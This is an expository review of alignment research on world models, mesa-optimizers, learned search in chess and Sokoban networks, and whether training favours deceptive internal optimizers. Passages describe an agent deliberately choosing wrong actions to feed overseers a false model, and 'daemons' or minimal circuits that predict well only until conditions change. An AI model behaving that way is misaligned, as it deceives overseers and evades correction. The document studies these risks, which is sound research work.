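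A second observer could instead attribute "exactly 20" and "exactly 21", and a third could attribute "19 to 21" and "20 to 22". All three interpretations satisfy the theorem, so the thermostat's behaviour doesn't determine what it believes. Virgo and colleagues accept this result and treat a model as partly the observer's choice, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. Only some attributions fit how the thermostat works, so the choice isn't arbitrary.

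Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as an example of a trivial model. It has only one state, so an observer has to attribute the same belief to it at all times, roughly that the door is in one of the states in which everything is fine. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, because their beliefs have to change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

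The theorem strengthens the old slogan if "has a model" means only that someone can describe the system in this way. It gives little support to arguments about AI risk, because those arguments assume a system that can foresee the results of its plans, and even a doorstop, which can't foresee anything, meets the theorem's conditions.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They prove that anyone can recover these estimates from a sufficiently capable agent by giving it a range of goals and observing its choices. They don't count a fixed policy as evidence of a model, since it may assign the same action to every state.

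The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of them and get from any one to any other. The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete every step of a repair or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, it is at least 80% as likely as the best agent to achieve any goal up to depth *n*.

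The proof works by offering the agent a choice that reveals what it knows. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door with probability *p*. Its goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or to press a green button and then have the door open more than *k* times in 100 pulls. The robot has to choose between these options with its first action.

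If *p* is 0.7, there will more likely than not be more than 69 openings, but not more than 70, so a perfect robot presses green for every *k* up to 69 and red from 70 onwards. If we ask about each *k* in turn and note where the robot switches, we can estimate *p* as 70/100, or 0.7. The constant policy of always pressing red satisfied Conant and Ashby's theorem, but here it would almost certainly fail when *k* was small.

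In general, if the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a transition has a probability of 50% and an agent does at least half as well as possible on goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate of that probability is within 10 percentage points of the truth. Getting within 1 point takes goals with 10,001 sub-goals.

A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Their choices don't let us put any limits on the probability of a particular transition. If such an agent prefers the red button to the green one, we may learn that red is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work.

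Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents varying amounts of experience and then recovered a model from each. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of the agents. Even so, as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error of the recovered models fell at about the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests the result doesn't depend on an agent being competent at everything, at least in an environment this small.

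Like Wentworth's theorem, this one derives the model from the variety of tasks, so it doesn't apply to a chess program that can pursue only one goal. For a general-purpose assistant, the claim that capable agents must have world models now depends on the premise that the assistant succeeds at enough long tasks of the right kind. A limited version of the claim about humans also follows. If an AI could reliably achieve many long goals that depend on how people respond to its actions, its choices would contain good estimates of those responses, but it wouldn't have to share people's values.

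### Knowing the odds without making a plan

The test goals require less of the agent than they seem to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Santiago Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. Its proof shows that after first choosing between red and green, an agent can move at random and still do as well as possible on these goals. The goals have no time limit, so the agent will eventually pull the lever often enough. The agent needs the knowledge that the proof extracts only for that first choice.

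Cifuentes notes the strange consequence that, even if every state looks the same to an agent, the theorem implies that its choices reveal how the environment works. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent could achieve a goal without ever finding out that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying environment. He adds that the result might also fail if speed mattered.

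Randomness causes another difficulty. In the original theorem, even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. But a robot that tosses a coin to choose between red and green succeeds half the time whatever *p* is. It therefore always does at least half as well as the best robot, yet its choices reveal nothing about *p*. Cifuentes therefore requires agents that act at random to have a failure rate below one half. He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. Each goal offers a choice between only two sequences, such as the door opening on each of the first three pulls or staying shut on each of the first five.

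Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. By Thobani's standard, this leaves the main question open. The robot has to act on the odds when it chooses a button, which is more than the spring or the rock does. But a long table of goals and first moves would pass the same test without calculating anything, and the person asking the questions would then be the one putting the model together. Whether a network searches through possible plans depends on how it works inside.

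Different abilities may also require different kinds of model. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. An agent can meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem without this causal knowledge. Suppose the pressure in a tank and the needle on its gauge always change together. An agent can predict both without knowing which one causes the other, and can achieve its goals as long as nothing interferes with either. If someone bends the needle, the agent needs to know that the needle doesn't control the pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

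The paper also proposes a use in AI safety. Several plans for overseeing AI systems need an accurate model of the environment to check whether an action is safe, but humans may not be able to build one for complicated settings. The model could instead be extracted from a capable agent's choices, and it would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks.

The model would be least reliable about rare events, which often matter most for safety. Even for a perfect agent and goals with 101 sub-goals, the error limit for a transition with a probability of one in a thousand is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The method also requires someone to describe the relevant states when setting the goals, which is hard if the agent understands the environment better than its overseers. It also assumes that the agent tries to achieve whatever goal it is given. An agent that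 deliberately chose the wrong action would give its overseers a false model, and they would have no independent model to check it against.

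## What counts as an optimizer inside a trained network

The robot in the last section could choose its button by looking it up in a table, or by comparing what would happen under several plans. A system that compares plans needs a way to score them. A scoring rule learned in training may differ from the reward the developers used, and the system could then skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made this worry precise by defining an *optimizer* as a system with three components:

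- *A set of possibilities*, such as outputs, plans or policies.
- *An internal search* through that set for possibilities that score high.
- *An objective* that provides the scores and is explicitly represented inside the system.

All three concern how the system works internally, so two systems can behave identically even if only one of them is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it was the designer who searched for a good shape.

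Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings with low error. Hubinger and colleagues call the training method the *base optimizer* and the criterion it optimizes the *base objective*. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective that guides its search is its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and the algorithm it runs, and doesn't imply that the network contains a smaller agent.

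In one example, an agent earns rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a later maze with blue doors, it might skilfully navigate to red objects that aren't doors.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a system that pushes the world in a consistent but unsafe direction. They assume that search is enough to produce this, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

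### Selection, control and stable end states

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), agrees that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but objects that the definition also excludes much more powerful things. He divides optimization into *selection* and *control*. In selection, a process can try many options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. For example, a program might test a thousand wing designs and print the best one. In control, a process gets a single attempt, and each action affects what it can do next.

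Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It might track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a formula, without ever comparing plans. Such a missile would have no goal by the 2019 definition. Demski thinks that a powerful controller without internal search could be severely misaligned, although it wouldn't deceive people as part of an explicit plan. He doesn't define the distinction formally, and suggests that selection and control may partly be two ways of analysing the same system.

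Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) treats optimization as a property of a whole physical system, such as a builder together with the building site, without singling out a part that does the optimizing. The whole is an *optimizing system* if it predictably moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even when disturbed on the way. Mathematicians call such target states attractors.

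A definition could also use behaviour alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits. If only 8 of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes are at least as good as the one it reaches, it has hit a target of 1 in 128, or 7 bits. But it is difficult to choose the target and the alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick has a "behavioural objective" if we allow objectives that reward whatever the brick does, like the utility function of Rohin Shah's twitching robot.

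### Four test cases

We can compare the definitions by applying them to a bottle cap, a thermostat, a table that lists a perfect move for every noughts-and-crosses position, and a chess engine that calculates ahead.

| Definition | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Noughts-and-crosses table | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search with an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |
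| Selection (Demski) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Control (Demski) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System that moves to a small set of states (Flint) | No | Yes, with the heater and room | Depends on what counts as small | Yes, with the board and a weaker opponent |
| Behaviour that fits some objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat represents its target temperature explicitly, but it doesn't evaluate alternatives. The heater, thermostat and room together return to that temperature after someone opens a window, so they meet Flint's definition. A capped bottle doesn't meet it, because spilled water never flows back into the bottle.

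The noughts-and-crosses table separates structure from behaviour most clearly. Someone had to search through the game to write the table, but looking up a move involves no search. A program that found the same moves by trying every continuation would play identically, but only the program would be an optimizer by the 2019 definition.

Under Flint's definition, it is unclear whether the table is an optimizer, because the answer depends on how the possible games are weighted. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, of which the first player wins 131,184 and draws 46,080. If every game has equal weight, a table that moves first and never loses hits a target containing 69% of all games. That target is not small, and hitting it amounts to about half a bit of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure.

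An optimizer can also fail to achieve anything. A chess engine with the wrong rule for how knights move would still search and score positions, but it would lose. A commenter under Demski's post made the general point that a search happens inside the system's model of the world, so it can succeed in the model but fail in reality.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

A chess engine searches because its programmers wrote a search procedure, but the alignment argument concerns networks that learn to search without one. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is useful for studying this because it combines a neural network that suggests moves with a separate, conventional program that searches through them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search program and looked for signs of look-ahead in the network, which still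 plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. Each has a single winning move (move 1), followed by the opponent's reply (move 2) and the player's next move (move 3). The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the activations for the square where move 3 ends affect the choice of move 1.

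Their main method was *activation patching*. They altered the board slightly in a way that changed the best move, ran the network on the altered board, and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board. If this changed the output a lot, that square held information the network was using. For the square of move 3, the average effect in one middle layer would lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered far less, and even the most influential of them in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

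They also trained a *probe*, a simple program built to read a fact from a network's activations. The probe predicted with 92% accuracy where move 3 would end. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't working out the moves by itself.

The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which the 2019 definition requires of an optimizer.

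*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines 609 positions in which a chess network gives two first moves about equal probability. Patching activations at the square of move 3 in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests that the network's choice depends on the later consequences of both moves. In longer puzzles, Cruz found weak traces of move 7 in the network's activations. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

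Even a real search may not determine what a network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the chess network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network had the right move at a middle layer but output a different one. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working.

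Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Its late layers increasingly favoured cautious play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The training procedure would not have favoured caution here. The network learns to imitate the results of the external search program, which gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average on these puzzles. The network's output therefore departs from its training objective, but there is no sign that it was searching for something else. A habit that works in ordinary games seems to override the result of the look-ahead. Hubinger and colleagues expected a mesa-optimizer's behaviour to follow from its mesa-objective, but this network suggests that other parts of a network can change that behaviour.

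### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied DRC agents, which process each view of the board several times before they move. Developers train them by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which means they don't give the agents a model of how moves change the board or a procedure for planning.

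In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. An agent must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. From the network's activations for each square, their probes could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

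To test the third condition, they designed levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations so that the plan followed the long route. The agent followed the altered plan and solved the level in up to 98.8% of cases when the plan was for its own path, and in up to 80.6% when it was for a box's path. In the same layer, similar changes in random directions succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

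The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent starts to draw an attractive route, reaches an obstacle and draws another. This looks like evaluation, but that interpretation is a judgement based on selected cases.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had separated plans from search, which Bush and colleagues' conditions combine. A *plan* is just a sequence of future actions. A *search* generates several possible plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. They found strong evidence of plans in their own DRC agent, including box movements that a probe could predict 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent also often walked in circles before pushing any boxes, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so, as if it were using the extra time to plan.

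However, they could not find a value attached to each plan or a mechanism for choosing between plans, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. If that is right, the agent would be a planner but not a mesa-optimizer.

A year later, several of the same researchers reached a different conclusion by studying the network's parameters directly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plan in what amounts to a set of maps of the board, one or more for each direction of movement. A high number on a square of the "right" map means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route in four steps:

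1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a route meets a wall, a negative number spreads back along it and erases the last few steps.
4. If two routes would send a box in different directions, the stronger mark suppresses the weaker one.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes appeared on the maps at first, then one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two maps, both routes stayed. In another test, erasing what the maps had stored from one step to the next lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the network's other stored information lowered it by only 10.5%, though the difference is partly because there were more maps to erase.

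This mechanism meets the first two parts of the 2019 definition, since the network generates alternative routes and selects among them. The agent is also a controller in Demski's sense, and would be even without plans. The agent and the level together meet Flint's definition as long as nothing pushes a box into a corner.

### Is there an objective, and does it differ from the reward?

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their agent settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They compare the numbers on its maps to a value function because targets produce positive numbers, obstacles produce negative ones, and the agent generally selects the option with the higher number.

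In training, the agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing a level, but loses 0.1 for every step. Unlike this reward, the numbers on the maps don't reflect the length of a route. The agent still tends to choose short routes because it finishes planning them sooner. Suppose a route grows by one square from each end in every round of processing. A route of 6 squares is complete after three rounds and one of 10 squares after five, so the short route can suppress the long one before the long one has formed. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

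This is a learned criterion that can differ from the training reward, but it is a weak example of what Hubinger and colleagues feared, because the agent still tries to put boxes on targets and the paper calls the difference benign. It is also debatable whether the objective is "explicitly represented", because the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search and isn't written anywhere as a score. The network fails the third part of the definition if we require an explicit score for everything the agent prefers. It passes if we accept any feature of the search that favours some results over others, but then the word "explicitly" adds little to the definition.

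The Sokoban studies found something close to a search with almost the right objective. The CoinRun agent is closer to the feared case because it learned a wrong goal, running to the end of the level instead of to the coin. But that experiment measured only behaviour, so it doesn't establish that the agent compared plans.

The claim that training can produce internal planning is therefore better supported than it was in 2019, at least for small networks in board games and puzzles. The argument that such planning is dangerous now depends on whether a network can learn a search whose objective differs from the reward in what to achieve, not just in how quickly to achieve it. To test this, researchers could train an agent on targets that share an irrelevant feature, as in the red-door example, and check which feature starts the backward search.

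### Language models

Language models offer a different candidate for a mesa-optimizer. Most of them are *transformers*, a type of network that can often pick up a pattern from examples in its input. After the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), a transformer may complete (4, ?) with 12. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers can do this by fitting a line to the examples, using a form of gradient descent that runs as the input passes through the network. Here, successive steps might move the line's slope from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.25, and on towards 3.

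This fits the first two parts of the 2019 definition, with slopes as the possibilities. The objective is to reduce the error on the examples, which can differ slightly from the training objective of predicting the next item. If one example contains a misprint, fitting it more closely makes the prediction worse. But Taufeeque and colleagues observe in their 2025 paper that fitting a line isn't the behaviour of an agent. The search ends with a number, and no part of it evaluates that number's effects on the world.

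Evidence that language models plan ahead is harder to interpret. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pal and colleagues, which partly predicted later words from a model's activations at an earlier word. This resembles the chess probe, but the study didn't focus on whether the information about later words influenced the current one. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced causes inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taufeeque and colleagues object that each resulting explanation is valid only for the prompt it was tested on, whereas an explanation based on a network's parameters applies to every input.

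Many newer models also reason in writing before they answer, and can draft several plans and reject some of them. If we count this text as part of the system, the system's search may be visible, but the rule for choosing the best draft can still be inside the network. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether such models internally optimize a goal.

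## Do compression and small circuits favour internal search?

Experiments can show that a particular network searches, but people who worry about mesa-optimizers also make a prediction about systems that nobody has trained yet. They expect training to produce networks that search internally even when developers never ask for this. Their main reason comes from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues:

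1. Training methods favour compact solutions.
2. Search is a compact way to produce complex behaviour.
3. Therefore, training on tasks that need complex behaviour tends to produce mesa-optimizers.

Hubinger and colleagues make this argument only "all else being equal", and they list several considerations against it. Recent texts still use it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, names compression as one of three pressures that "render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems". The lecture text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) is more cautious, saying that a model may do better by searching for an answer than by memorizing one for every situation.

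### Why search is compact

Suppose a program has to get through one long maze, an example from the 2019 paper. The program could store a list of every turn, which would take 10,000 bits if the maze has 10,000 junctions with two exits each. A general program that finds a path through any maze might take 4,000 bits. A training method that favours short programs strongly enough would select the general one, and so produce a mesa-optimizer after training on a single maze.

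This works only if the task has some structure. There are 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible lists of 10,000 turns, but fewer than 2<sup>4,001</sup> programs of up to 4,000 bits, so almost none of the lists can be produced by a program that short. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that a classifier trained on random noise would gain little from compression.

Search also has to be shorter than every other method, not just a list. For example, a program that checks whether a number is divisible by three is short and fast, but it doesn't search. Hubinger and colleagues accept that simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses, but suggest that a network might have to learn something like a search to play chess and Go well, because the positions are so varied.

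A small model supports the case for internal search, based on the variety of tasks instead of compactness. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits and has to prepare an agent for *N* mazes, each of which needs a completely different policy. If training uses all its bits to tune the agent for particular mazes, each maze gets 1,000/*N* bits. Training could instead build a search procedure that works in every maze. If each bit of search ability takes 20 bits of training, the agent gets 50 bits in every maze. Tuning is better with 10 mazes, because it supplies 100 bits per maze, but search is better with 100 mazes, because tuning then supplies only 10.

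In general, the model predicts that training will choose the amount of search *x* that maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x

where *P* is the total training effort and f(x) is the cost of building a search procedure of strength *x*. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and search becomes more attractive. But the assumption that each maze needs a completely different policy does much of the work. If a habit such as following the left-hand wall succeeds in many mazes, training doesn't have to pay for it separately in each one. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

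### Length against running time

A short program can take a long time to run. A maze on a grid of four squares by five can be described with 20 bits, each marking one square as open or blocked. Suppose a program has to decide whether such a maze has an open route from the top left corner to the bottom right. There are 2<sup>20</sup> possible mazes, so a table with a one-bit answer for each takes 1,048,576 bits.

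One search program tries all 976 routes that never visit the same square twice. Another starts in the top left corner and marks each open square next to one it has already marked. Suppose each program is 4,000 bits long, checking a square takes one step, and looking up an entry in the table takes 20 steps.

| Method | Length in bits | Steps per maze, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
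| Trying every route | 4,000 | 19,520 |
| Spreading from the start | 4,000 | 80 |

A training method that penalizes only length favours either search program over the table, while one that penalizes only running time favours the table over both. If it penalizes both, the result depends on how many bits of length each step of running time counts for. The table beats the program that tries every route once a step counts for 54 bits or more, but it beats the program that spreads out from the start only if a step counts for over 17,000 bits.

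Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to work against them. The penalty on running time is related to a *speed prior*, which Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) describe in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* as a probability distribution that gives low probability to sequences that no program can compute efficiently.

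In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Evan Hubinger points out that a strong enough penalty on running time produces a table that memorizes everything and is useless for any input it doesn't contain. His example is a program that learns to predict how balls bounce around a box. If only neighbouring balls collide during training, the fastest program checks only neighbours. With 100 balls that have six neighbours each, it checks 300 pairs instead of 4,950, but its predictions fail once the balls mix. A useful penalty therefore has to favour simplicity as well as speed, and nobody knows which balance would keep the benefits of both.

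### Christiano's question

Before the 2019 paper, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether selecting for efficiency alone would prevent unintended optimizers, which he called *daemons*. A daemon might make good predictions only because it has worked out that training eliminates bad predictors, and it might stop doing so when conditions change.

Christiano posed the question for *Boolean circuits*, which are networks of logic gates that each combine one or two bits into one. He asked whether a *minimal circuit*, one that solves a problem with as few gates as possible, can be a daemon.

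Paul Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would not contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out that it should predict well before doing so. A circuit that skipped this reasoning would give the same answers with fewer gates. Building on this argument, Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that no minimal circuit can be a mesa-optimizer, though they call the conjecture speculative.

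Christiano's first and most serious difficulty was understanding what the question meant. He had no precise definition of "daemon", "optimization" or a "generic problem", and hoped to find better concepts while working on the answer. Without restricting the problem, the answer is trivially yes. If a circuit's task is to simulate any program it is given, even the smallest such circuit will simulate a scheming program when given one. But such tasks are hard to exclude without first defining what they contain. He also warned that a daemon's reasoning might be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could separate them.

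One reader doubted the intuition itself. Evolution gave humans a taste for food and friendship because working out from first principles how to leave the most descendants would have taken too much computation. A small circuit might likewise pursue useful subgoals directly, and keep pursuing them even when they no longer served the original goal. Christiano agreed this was important. On this view, selecting for efficiency could remove both the reasoning behind deception and the reasoning that connects a system's behaviour to the intended goal.

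### A task whose smallest circuit is deceptive

Hubinger tried to answer Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He uses "deceptive" broadly, for a model that fails harmfully because of how it generalizes. His counterexample relies on *meta-learning*, in which a system learns how to learn. For example, a network might receive a few labelled photographs of unfamiliar animals, work out a rule for telling them apart, and apply it to a new photograph.

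The argument has five steps:

1. Take a set of tasks, each of them a Markov decision process, and require a certain average score across the set.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit that reaches this score searches for a good policy for whichever task it faces, then runs that policy.
3. Assume that for at least one task, the policy it finds is deceptive.
4. Combine the tasks into one large task. It begins by selecting one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability, and from then on is identical to that task.
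5. A circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest one that reaches the required score on both. It is deceptive in part of the large task.

For instance, a circuit that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on three tasks averages 0.7. In the combined task, each task comes up a third of the time, so the circuit's expected score is also 0.7. Therefore, if the two assumptions hold, the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive.

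Hubinger defends the assumption about deception by arguing that finding a policy quickly doesn't mean finding one that runs quickly. A programmer with ten minutes to write a sorting program will probably write a simple one that runs slowly. Similarly, a small circuit that has to find policies with little computation may find ones that waste computation when they run, including on deception. Selecting the outer circuit for its size therefore doesn't guarantee that the policies it finds will avoid this waste.

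*Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that a quick search will tend to find simple policies, since these are the easiest to specify, and that simple policies are likely to be deceptive. The counterexample therefore assumes a version of the compression argument, namely that a preference for simplicity leads to optimizers with the wrong goals.

### What the proof uses

A commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception. If we replace "is deceptive" with "turns left at some point", every step still holds. The proof doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. The reverse is trivial, since a single task is a set with one member. The commenter concluded that Hubinger had proved two open problems equivalent.

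Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that the details about search were meant to make the assumptions plausible, and that he would have less confidence in similar assumptions about other properties. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the theorem adds little to the case for deception, because almost all of the support has to come from the informal argument about why a small circuit would search and what it would find.

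Rohin Shah questioned that story. People use machine learning to recognize images because they don't know how to write the program directly, but a directly written program would be faster. The smallest circuit is by definition the best one possible, whether or not anyone knows how to find it. Shah argued that the reason to expect it to leave out deception is also a reason to expect it to leave out search and contain the results instead. If there are several tasks, the circuit could identify which one it has been given and run a policy built for that task.

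Hubinger replied that an ordinary computer can store a huge table and read one entry, but a circuit has to contain gates for the whole table, so a table does poorly when circuits are judged by size. He added that the table grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where he doubted that anything could do much better than gradient descent. Shah accepted that a table wouldn't work for unlimited inputs, but still expected the best solution to be a collection of very good rules of thumb.

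The maze task illustrates why this question is hard to settle. A circuit that checks each of the 976 routes separately needs up to 19,519 gates. A circuit that works outward from the start needs fewer than 2,000, because routes through the same squares share most of their computation. The smallest circuit may share even more. If none of its gates corresponds to a particular route, it is unclear whether the circuit is searching.

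Christiano considered Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his own question. He then asked more narrowly whether selecting for small circuits can itself cause deception, or whether the deception always comes from some other search inside the circuit. Later posts disagree about the original result. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* includes the rebuttal that, with varied enough tasks and large enough models, penalties on length and on time both select for systems that learn. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) does not fully accept Hubinger's proof. Hubinger concluded only that penalizing computation can't be the whole solution.

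### Search on a fixed budget

Neither shortest programs nor smallest circuits are a close match for deep learning. Developers choose a network's size before training, and an ordinary network takes the same amount of computation to run whatever its parameters are, so learning one method rather than another can't make it smaller or faster.

Ivan Vendrov uses this fact against the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Description length ignores running time, so a program that runs until the end of the universe can count as simple. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead has to find the parameters that give the best approximate answer within a fixed amount of computation, which in Vendrov's example is 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each.

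The whole budget is 5 billion multiplications. If evaluating one plan properly takes 500 million, the network can compare at most ten plans, and comparing ten would use the whole budget. It might do better to use that computation on a large collection of heuristics that usually suggest a good action immediately. Vendrov therefore doubts that search would be worth the computation in most realistic tasks, and thinks gradient descent's bias towards short descriptions, if it has one, is too weak to make up for this.

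Vendrov allows for some exceptions. A network may learn to search in randomly generated mazes, where there are few regularities to exploit. His argument also applies only to what Abram Demski calls selection, so gradient descent could still produce a powerful controller that pursues a goal without comparing options. And future training methods might favour compression more strongly, as evolution does by fitting the plan for a brain into a genome. When asked how his post related to Hubinger's proof, he said he rejected one of its premises, that search is computationally optimal. He was also discussing what training produces by default, while Hubinger was asking whether a penalty on computation could rule out deception.

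Hubinger and colleagues had already given another reason why training may never reach search, even if search is the best solution that fits in the network. Gradient descent follows only the local slope, and an incomplete search procedure may be no use at all. For example, a maze solver that can't remember which squares it has visited may go round in circles.

### Is search always slow?

John Wentworth replied to Vendrov in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He thinks critics imagine search as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is wasteful. A person planning a trip to the grocery store finds a free hour in her calendar, picks the shop nearest to where she will be, and fills in the details later, without listing possible trips. Wentworth calls a process *general-purpose search* if it can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan that achieves it, however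 it finds the plan.

Efficient search needs rules of thumb, and Wentworth argues that a compact system can generate them. One way is to ignore some of a problem's constraints. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the best route is a straight line to the exit, so it makes sense to first explore directions that reduce the straight-line distance. The same rule helps with many destinations, so the system doesn't need a new one for each goal. A search procedure that accepts many goals can also call itself to solve parts of a problem, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento on the way to Seattle.

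Wentworth also gives a reason why gradient descent might favour compact solutions in a network of fixed size. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters with 256 possible values each. If one solution requires particular values for 100 of them, the other 900 can vary freely, so 256<sup>900</sup> settings implement it. A solution that fixes 300 parameters has only 256<sup>700</sup>. If training were equally likely to find any setting that works, it would find the more compact solution 256<sup>200</sup> times as often.

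That last condition is an assumption about inductive bias, and it doesn't guarantee a preference for simple behaviour. When a commenter on Vendrov's post defended a similar argument, Vendrov gave the counterexample of a model that is a single square matrix. Some matrices behave more simply than others because they discard part of their input, but a randomly chosen matrix almost certainly discards nothing. The argument therefore needs evidence about the networks people actually train.

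Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "search". Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition would include methods that calculate the best answer directly without considering alternatives, such as the standard procedure for solving linear equations. Another commenter thought it would include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes any method that works for only a few problems. *Searching for Search* (2022) says that researchers find they don't know what search is once they try to describe the general kind of computation they are worried about.

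The definition of search affects what the argument can establish. Wentworth's broad kind of search is more likely to be worth the capacity it uses, but it may not have the explicitly represented objective that made mesa-optimizers worrying in 2019. Vendrov's narrow kind is closer to that original concern, but harder to fit into limited capacity.

### Whether search is worth its cost

The compactness of search alone can no longer support the argument. The argument now depends on the premise that, on the tasks companies use for training, search improves performance more than anything else the network could do with the same computation. Hubinger's counterexample needs a similar premise, because it assumes that the smallest circuit learns a policy instead of storing one.

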